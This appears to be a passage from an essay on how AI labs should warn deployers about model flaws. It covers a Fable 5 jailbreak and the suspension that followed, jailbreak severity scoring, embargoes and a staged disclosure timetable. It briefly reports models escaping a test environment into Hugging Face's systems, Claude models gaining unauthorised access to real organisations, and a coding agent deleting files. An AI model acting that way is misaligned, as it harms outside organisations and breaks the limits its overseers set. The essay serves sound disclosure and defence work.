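The jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. In Amazon's tests, the model found several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to a Mythos-level model and involved only routine defensive work.

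Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, agreed after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

The government still had good reason to worry that Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that he feared military intelligence users in countries such as Russia or China could use the models, according to ITWeb. Officials had a report from a large cloud provider that had strong commercial reasons to want Fable 5 to succeed. They also had Anthropic's own descriptions of how dangerous the underlying model would be without safeguards. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that used Mythos as the main example of a threat to national security. A narrow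 bypass found within two days of launch might have been the first sign of a wider one, and Anthropic's comparison with other models needed checking because the company had a stake in the result. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access rather than dismissing it as isolated.

In terms of the rule, the government thought H was so large that even a small p justified acting at once. Anthropic's reply concerned both H and e. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, then Fable 5 adds little harm and withdrawing it prevents little. An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. But that claim concerns a model's overall capabilities,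 while the available evidence concerned what one jailbreak had obtained from Fable 5.

I think Anthropic had the better case on the evidence that later became public.

The other models' results were easy to reproduce. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But an official would have had little of this information on the Friday afternoon. A suspension of a day or two, while the two sides ran the comparison together, would have caused far less disruption than one of more than two weeks.

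Warning customers about the jailbreak itself would have achieved almost nothing, because deployers couldn't fix the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Customers needed advance notice that they would lose the model, but this was impossible because the order took effect immediately.

#### The return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the cloud providers to follow. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had by then also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6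 to vetted partners.

The repair slightly changed the product, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A deployer that tested its own product on the launch version in June had good reason to test it again in July.

### Rating the danger of a jailbreak

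After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The aim was to let labs and governments describe a jailbreak in the same terms before deciding what to do about it. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
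- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

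The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a prompt that produces a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

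Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. A lab that wanted a low level could still get one by giving the jailbreak low scores on the axes.

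Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity level depends on timing. Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of programs use, and it became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same vulnerability today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

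Anthropic had made the same argument about Fable 5. On its account of the tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain, and a zero would settle the matter. It is sensible to ask what an attacker gains, but Anthropic, which drafted the scale, had just been in a dispute over this criterion. Measuring against a moving baseline also means that if ten models can all help with the same attack, each scores zero and no lab has a reason to treat its own model as a problem.

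The scale rates danger but doesn't specify which deployers or users a lab should warn. Capability gain and breadth help estimate H, and the other two axes help estimate how soon and how likely the harm is. Nothing in the scale corresponds to e or C, so a jailbreak that the lab can block with its own filter could get the same CJS-4 rating as one in an open-weight model, where everyone running a copy has to act. The scale also covers only jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, so the Codex file deletions wouldn't get a score, even though users had to change a setting.

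Anthropic mostly promised to act on the ratings internally or with the government. It said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and would notify the appropriate government counterparts of significant jailbreaks. It made no similar promise to deployers in that announcement.

By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, was also proposing a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software vulnerabilities. CVSS has the same limitation. A score of 9.8 shows an administrator that a vulnerability is severe, but not whether the affected software is on their network.

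A lab also can't rate a jailbreak it never hears about. To collect reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) still argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they had found.

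### Flaws the lab has already fixed

The rule is still fairly clear after a lab has fixed a flaw on its own servers, as long as H now means the harm left behind. A warning would avert almost nothing if the flaw was a jailbreak that nobody used and no copies of the model exist elsewhere. But if the model spent three weeks writing faulty code, users may still need a warning because the fix doesn't remove the code it already wrote.

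Anthropic faced the second kind of case in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published that September, describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers later increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used the coding agent Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

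The second bug occasionally made the model choose highly improbable words. An answer to a question in English might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The third came from a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and could make the system drop the most probable next word from consideration.

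Users didn't need a warning about stray Thai characters, which they could see for themselves, but a developer whose code was only slightly worse than usual might not have noticed. The postmortem listed the dates and models involved, which was enough for that developer to decide whether to recheck work from late August, but it didn't identify the bad answers. The warning therefore probably did little to reduce the harm (a small e), though it also imposed little burden (a small C) because a blog post doesn't interrupt anyone.

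The announcement also confirmed to users that the problems they had reported were real, a benefit that the rule leaves out. Users had been complaining for weeks, and Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed the degradation they described. Its privacy rules also limited how far engineers could look into conversations that users had not reported. A lab in that position depends on complaints, and people have less reason to send them if no one ever confirms the problems.

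Other labs can also learn from an announcement. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If OpenAI had repaired its test environment without disclosing the breach, those three cases might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

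A lab can publish fixes in a log that customers consult when they want to, and save emails and on-screen notices for flaws that customers still need to act on. A deployer that later finds strange output from August can then look up what went wrong that month. The main argument for silence about repaired flaws is that people have limited attention, and someone who hears about every one may stop reading before the one that matters. That is a reason to limit emails and notices, but not to leave fixes out of the log.

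### Crying wolf

The decision rule can lead to many false alarms. In the invented example it favours warning at p = 0.1, so nine out of ten such warnings would concern flaws that turn out not to be real or usable. If false alarms cause people to stop listening, each one makes later warnings less effective, and C should include that loss.

The loss can be big enough to change the decision. Suppose the lab expects to send five more warnings, each about an expected harm of $5 million, and a false alarm now would reduce e for all of them from 0.3 to 0.27. Each later warning would avert $150,000 less, or $750,000 less in total. The present warning has a 90% chance of being false, so the expected loss is $675,000. Adding this to the original $1 million brings C to $1.675 million, which exceeds the warning's expected benefit of $1.5 million, so the warning is no longer worth sending. A lab therefore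 needs to know whether false alarms reduce the response, and by how much.

Most of the evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Their statistical model controlled for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. These are large effects, about as important as how early the warning came. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings, so places with many false alarms may have differed in some other way that the model missed.

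Joseph Ripberger and colleagues surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region for *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), asking how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the system's actual record where they lived. These findings fit the story of the boy who cried wolf quite well, although they rely on what people said they would do.

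Two further studies cast doubt on that simple account. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action, consistent with Simmons and Sutter's results. But a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents believed the ratio to be. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. Someone who sees a tornado pass two miles away may consider the warning correct, while a neighbour who sees only rain may not.

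JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect on behaviour in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

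These results conflict, and differences in method only partly explain why. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, while the other three studies relied on self-reports. Lim and colleagues studied a single region where tornadoes are often deadly, so residents there may shelter regardless of past false alarms. All four studies compared people or places that already differed, and none could assign some towns more false alarms than others.

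In a laboratory experiment for *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that gave more or fewer false alarms. More false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but the effect was modest, and small changes in the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

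False alarms probably do some damage, though less than forecasters have feared. The damage may be greater among deployers. Sheltering from a tornado takes half an hour, while switching models may take a team several days, and a company that has switched twice for nothing may be reluctant to do it again. Unlike the weather service, a lab that issues a false alarm also casts doubt on a product it sells. On the other hand, deployers can understand an explanation of why a suspected flaw came to nothing, and Mileti and Sorensen argued that false alarms need not weaken later responses if people understand the reasons for them.

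### Correcting a mistaken alert

Issuing a tornado warning can be the right decision even if no tornado follows. Some alerts, though, are mistakes, and then it matters a great deal how quickly and widely the correction spreads.

During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, the state's emergency agency knew within minutes that no missile was coming. It posted this on social media at 8:20 a.m., 13 minutes after the alert, but didn't send a correction to people's phones until 8:45. A Federal Communications Commission investigation found that the worker who sent the alert had mistaken a drill for a real attack, and that the agency hadn't prepared to retract a false alert. While residents were sheltering in their bathtubs, staff had to work out what to say and how to send it.

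Los Angeles County corrected itself faster in January 2025, when several large wildfires were burning. On the afternoon of 9 January it meant to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, on the county's western edge, but sent it to nearly all of its 10 million residents. The text referred only to "your area", so people many miles from the fire couldn't tell it wasn't meant for them. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later, but stray alerts kept arriving into the next day, and its emergency director apologised and pleaded with residents not to turn off alerts on their phones. Losing people's attention was worse here than in Hawaii, because the danger was real and some of them would need the next message.

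A lab could avoid both problems with fairly little effort. It could write the retraction before it sends the warning, then send any retraction to the same addresses through the same channel. If the warning names the affected versions and settings, a customer who receives it by mistake can see that it doesn't apply. Retracting a warning about a model flaw is harder in one respect than retracting a missile alert, because a missile either arrives or doesn't. A lab that fails to reproduce a flaw for a week hasn't proved that nobody else can, so it may often have to lower its estimate of p in public without ever reaching zero.

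### Too many alerts

People can also tire of accurate alerts. In hospitals, for example, prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were medically sound because the doctor already knew about the interaction or had planned to monitor the patient. But doctors who see many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

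In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder during the same patient visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. The researchers didn't randomly assign the number of reminders, and sicker patients generate more of them, so some of the decline may reflect busier visits.

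Deployers are more like these clinicians than like households in a tornado. Every week they receive security notices from dozens of suppliers, mostly about software they don't use or have already updated. Frequent warnings also slowed the players in Leik and colleagues' business game. A lab can't control other companies' notices, but it can avoid repeating its own and send each one only to the accounts that used the affected model. If 50 of 1,000 customers have an agent with permission to delete files, writing to those 50 prevents nearly all the harm that writing to everyone would, and the other 950 are more likely to open the next message.

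## Whom to tell first, and how much

A lab that sends a warning has to choose who gets it first and how much detail to include. With jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and conventional security bugs, the details that deployers need may also help attackers. But if the lab stays silent until it has fixed the flaw, deployers have no time to prepare and remain exposed to anyone who discovers it independently.

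### Coordinated disclosure

Software developers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, which usually has five steps:

1. A researcher privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. Its reports typically give the impact, the affected versions and the steps for reproducing the problem.
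2. The maintainer confirms that the flaw is real and works out how serious it is. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures nervous maintainers that a private report is "a head start" and not a breach.
3. The maintainer writes a fix and tests it.
4. The maintainer gives advance notice to selected organisations that need time to prepare, such as companies that distribute the software or host it for others.
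5. The maintainer publishes the fix with an advisory, a notice that identifies the flaw, the versions affected and the remedy.

Until the last step, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret while the maintainer prepares a fix. Embargoes often have a time limit. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, sets a maximum of 90 days. OpenAI sets no fixed limit when it reports flaws in other people's software, but may publish without the maintainer's consent if attacks have started or the maintainer isn't acting. A fixed limit stops a maintainer from delaying a fix indefinitely in secret, but it can expire before a difficult repair is finished.

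AI has made embargoes harder to keep. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that the large number of AI-assisted reports was causing more accidental embargo breaches before fixes were ready. One option was to make reports public on arrival so that more people could help. Greg (2026), replying on the same mailing list, argued that dropping embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. Jacob, another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, was angry that a project had made a report public, and described using language models to collect sensitive details from engineers' public comments. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

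### Why advance lists leak

Every organisation on an advance list is another chance for the secret to get out. If n recipients each leak with probability q, independently of one another, then

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 10 recipients it is about 10%, and with 200 it is about 87%.

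A shorter embargo also lowers the risk of a leak. If each recipient's 1% chance of leaking is spread evenly over five weeks, it is about 0.2% in any one week. Telling the same 50 organisations only a week ahead then cuts the chance of a leak from 39% to just under 10%.

Whether to add a recipient depends on how much harm it can prevent. If a leak would add harm equal to half of H, the harm the flaw would do without a warning, then a recipient with a 1% chance of leaking (q) adds at most 0.5% of H in expected harm. Telling it early is worthwhile only if doing so prevents more harm than that. A hosting company that can protect a tenth of all users would easily prevent enough, but a start-up with a few hundred customers probably wouldn't.

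Real recipients don't all have the same q, and nobody has good figures for it. A company with thousands of staff has more ways to leak than a company with ten. Some leaks also do less harm than others, since a release date is much less useful to an attacker than working attack code.

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can update their own products. On 8 July 2025, Microsoft patched flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, but attackers had begun exploiting them the day before. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether someone in the programme had leaked the details. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so others knew there was something to look for. Microsoft later stopped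 giving attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would stay in the programme but get a general written description instead, which reduced what a leak could reveal.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest recent warning led by an AI lab was about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, not flaws in an AI model. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two bugs, together known as PHP2Shell, that under the right conditions let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. AI models helped to find the bugs.

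In 2024, a developer first noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that nobody had found a way to exploit the problem and that every proposed fix risked breaking something else. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

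#### Two months of preparation

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had been deleting Codex users' files. On 11 August it reported that attackers could exploit the old memory problem after all. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it on 24 August. Three teams found the problem within two weeks, so attackers with similar tools might have found it too.

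PHP's maintainers led the work on the fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a coalition, including Wiz and Cloudflare, that helped with research and prepared protections before the flaws became public. Companies such as Cloudflare carry traffic for many websites and can filter out attacks before they reach sites that have not yet updated. OpenAI and its partners also told the US cybersecurity agency CISA, two White House offices and governments abroad about the flaws.

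The maintainers planned to release the fixes on 22 October. The two flaws' identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, 70 days after Calif's report. An incorrect release time and severity score circulated with them. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that PHP brought the release forward by a day. Purported demonstrations of an attack were also circulating, but the Foundation found no working version before the release.

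PHP's public notice that day gave the new release time, 14:00 UTC on 21 October, and rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10. It didn't describe the flaws or name the affected versions. Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026) reported that PHP also reserved the right to publish earlier if details got out or attacks began. The notice let site owners make sure someone was at work the next day, which was useful even though they could do little else. Drupal's *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) relayed the notice to people who run websites on Drupal, a publishing system written in PHP, and told them to set aside time for the update.

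The leak of the identifiers can't explain the first attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the identifiers appeared. Either someone had passed on details earlier, or an attacker had found the flaw independently. The embargo failed near the end, when the most people would have known, which fits the leak calculation. But no one has publicly traced the source, so the case doesn't confirm the calculation.

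#### Update or go offline

When the patches came out, the FBI recommended that operators take their websites offline if they couldn't update immediately. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, passed on similar advice. Many operators were already cautious, and *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reported that many sites had gone offline before the patches arrived.

Governments followed the advice themselves. McHugh and Burrows (2026) report in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* that Britain warned that some limited services might be offline temporarily, and Japan took down parts of some government sites. Finland's government site had recovered by 22 October but was still restoring some content. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told McHugh and Burrows that some sites were probably still down because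 they needed different patches, which their operators had to wait for and then test. Bringing the release forward hadn't helped with this. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after the release date changed.

Establishing how many sites updated, and how fast, is harder. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* scans the internet and records an update when a server it previously saw on an affected version reports a fixed one. A completion rate measured this way could be too high or too low. Some software distributors copy a security fix into an old version without changing the version number, so a protected server can look exposed. A site that goes offline drops out of the scan, and its owner may or may not have updated it.

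The attacks stayed fairly small. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attempts to exploit the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days, with new addresses steady at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had no obvious reason to play them down. On 23 October, Kovacs's *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (2026) reported that criminals who run a large network of hijacked devices had joined the attacks, but that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported the first confirmed exploitation.

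The preparation probably deserves some of the credit. CrowdSec had a filter running more than three hours before PHP released its fix, and blocked attempts from 17 addresses before the official CVE entries appeared. But CrowdSec also found that no public attack code worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. That was lucky, and the same preparation might have looked much worse if reliable attack code had been public.

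Two days after the patches came out, someone publicly disclosed another PHP flaw that let attackers run code on a server. Arghire (2026) reported on 19 November, in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, that PHP was still preparing the fix. By then, attackers and site owners had known about the flaw for almost four weeks, and only the attackers could do much with the information.

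#### OpenAI's five stages

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a five-stage procedure that OpenAI proposed for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use frontier models to look for ways around the fix. Second, selected organisations get a head start so that they can adapt the fix or write filters. Governments come third. Fourth, once the plans are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting providers and operators. Finally, they release the patch, and everyone involved publishes guidance and keeps helping operators to install it.

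Who hears early depends on whether an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers make the final decision. Recipients get different amounts of detail, from signs of an attack in network records to a working demonstration of it. A leak, an attack, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair would be a reason to change the timetable.

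OpenAI asked for advice on how long an embargo should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. The leak formula helps with the second question, but only if someone starts to record how often advance lists leak.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

OpenAI wrote this plan for software that many organisations share. OpenAI's procedures for security bugs in its own products don't cover jailbreaks, which it excludes from its policy on vulnerability identifiers and directs to separate channels. So labs have much less detailed plans for warning people about flaws in their own models than about flaws in other people's software.

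Flaws in hosted models are easier to handle in one respect. Every PHP site needed an update, so a great many people had to hear about it. A lab can often block a jailbreak on its own servers without telling any deployer beforehand, which avoids the part of the advance list that is longest and most likely to leak. The lab can also keep the change private, whereas anyone can compare PHP's public source code before and after a patch to work out what was wrong.

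But a fix for a model is often partial. Installing the right PHP update closes both holes, whereas even the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 suspension let through a small share of attempts. If a lab publishes the full method as soon as it has a fix, attackers can look for variations that still work. The lab can still tell deployers publicly which models were affected, what kind of harm was possible and when the fix took effect, since none of that requires publishing the prompts.

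A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on rival models. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws "transferable". If a lab fixes its own model and then publishes the flaw, it can expose the customers of every lab that hasn't fixed theirs. The embargo on publication therefore has to last until the other labs have had a fair chance to respond, with a deadline so that the slowest lab can't extend it forever.

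Downloaded copies are the worst case, because there may be no fix to wait for. PHP had a milder version of this problem with older releases that no longer received official updates. Its security team prepared source-code fixes for three of them, but users had to find and install the fixes themselves. Someone running an open-weight model may have nothing to install. An embargo can give companies that host the model time to add a filter or offer a replacement, but it can't make existing copies safe. Once those companies have had that time, keeping the flaw's existence secret mostly hurts people who run the model in good faith, while publishing how to exploit it could help attackers for as long as copies remain in use.

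### Reporting one flaw to every lab it affects

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on four labs' models currently has to write four reports, and may not know where to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

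In 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports in a standard format and pass them to everyone who could help, including labs, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. The public would hear later. The Center would also set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988, giving researchers somewhere to go when a company ignores them.

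Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built part of such a system in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only eight of the 12 systems coordinated with other organisations. Developers said they needed to know which model and version the person had used, and how and where they had accessed it, but most forms collected little more than the model's name. That makes it hard to warn the right deployers, because a flaw may affect a pinned version on the API but not the lab's own app.

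FLARE-AI asks a few questions to classify the flaw, shows only the fields that matter for that type, and produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can download it or send it to several labs, coordinators and incident databases at once. Only six fields are required. FLARE-AI saves reporters from entering the same information repeatedly, but it can't make anyone act on the report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the project launched in July 2026 and can route reports to the CERT Coordination Center, but it depends on labs choosing to take part.

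Labs can also tell each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about flaws and how to deal with them. Labs outside the forum are not part of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a jailbreak reported to one lab reaches the others.

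Telling rival labs should usually be an easy decision. If each of six labs has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is about 6%, and each lab can protect millions of people through a server-side fix. A central body is riskier because it would hold many unfixed jailbreaks at once, and one break-in could release them all. It would therefore need to delete working prompts after passing them on, or hold only enough information to identify the labs affected. App developers, whom Longpre and Appel also include, are much more numerous, so sending them the same technical report would add far more risk than protection.

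### The dispute over confidentiality terms

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers to find jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements do more to protect the labs' reputations than the public. They also say it's unclear whether a participant may tell a second lab about a jailbreak that works on its model too.

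The labs have a serious reason for secrecy. Nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they are online, and a prompt that stops working on one model may still work on another. Publishing full details of this kind of flaw after an ordinary 90-day embargo would be reckless.

But this is a reason to keep the prompts and outputs secret, and the agreements cover much more. A second lab can't fix its model if it doesn't know about the jailbreak, and deployers can't judge a product if they never learn that its safeguards failed. Strict terms may also backfire, because some researchers decide not to sign and publish on social media instead, with no embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers tell governments and other affected labs immediately and describe the work in general terms after a fix or a deadline.

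Anthropic already accepts something similar for cyberattacks. Its programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. It lets people report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government forced the suspension. They may be right, but another reason could be that weapons information stays dangerous for longer than most software vulnerabilities. Even so, nothing about weapons makes it safer to leave a second lab uninformed.

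### A staged scheme

A lab could combine these lessons into a timetable for a flaw that attackers can exploit. The periods below are examples. A lab should shorten them if it needs less preparation, and lengthen them only if an organisation needs the time to protect people.

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Other labs whose models may have the flaw | As soon as the lab confirms it | Enough to reproduce the flaw and test a fix, sent over a secure channel |
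| Cloud providers and companies that host open-weight copies | About a week before publication | Which models and versions to protect, plus a filter or replacement and a way to test it |
| Large deployers that must change something | About two days before | The affected versions, the change to make, a fallback model and the publication time, but not the method |
| Small deployers | At publication | The same instructions, and whether their cloud provider has already protected them |
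| End users | At publication, if they have something to do | What to switch off, disconnect or recheck, and the dates affected |
| The public | At publication, with a fuller account later | That the flaw exists, how serious it is and who has fixed it, but not prompts that still work |

Suppose the lab tells six other labs four weeks ahead, 10 hosting companies one week ahead and 40 large deployers two days ahead. If each has a 0.2% chance of leaking in any week, the chance of at least one leak is about 9%. Telling all 56 four weeks ahead would raise it to about 36%. This comparison understates the benefit of staggering the warnings, because it treats every leak as equally harmful even though the 40 deployers never receive the method.

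Large deployers get two days because they may have to retest a product used by millions of people, and rushed changes can do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes November outages, reportedly linked to hurried patching, at organisations including Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Two days won't be enough for some deployers, but those that can't finish in time can at least prepare to turn the feature off.

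The scheme favours big companies, which is unfair to small deployers whose customers face the same danger. OpenUK makes a related complaint about paid services that give subscribers repaired open-source software first. A lab can reduce the unfairness by choosing early recipients based on how many people they can protect, regardless of how much they spend. It can also have cloud providers install filters for everyone before publication, so that many small deployers are partly protected before they hear of the flaw.

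A lab should also write the notices for every group before it tells the first outsider. If news of the flaw leaks or attacks begin on day three, the lab can send them all that day. Some deployers will be unprepared, and the fix may not be ready, but deployers can still switch off the affected feature or remove an agent's access while they wait.

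## Getting the notice to the people who need it

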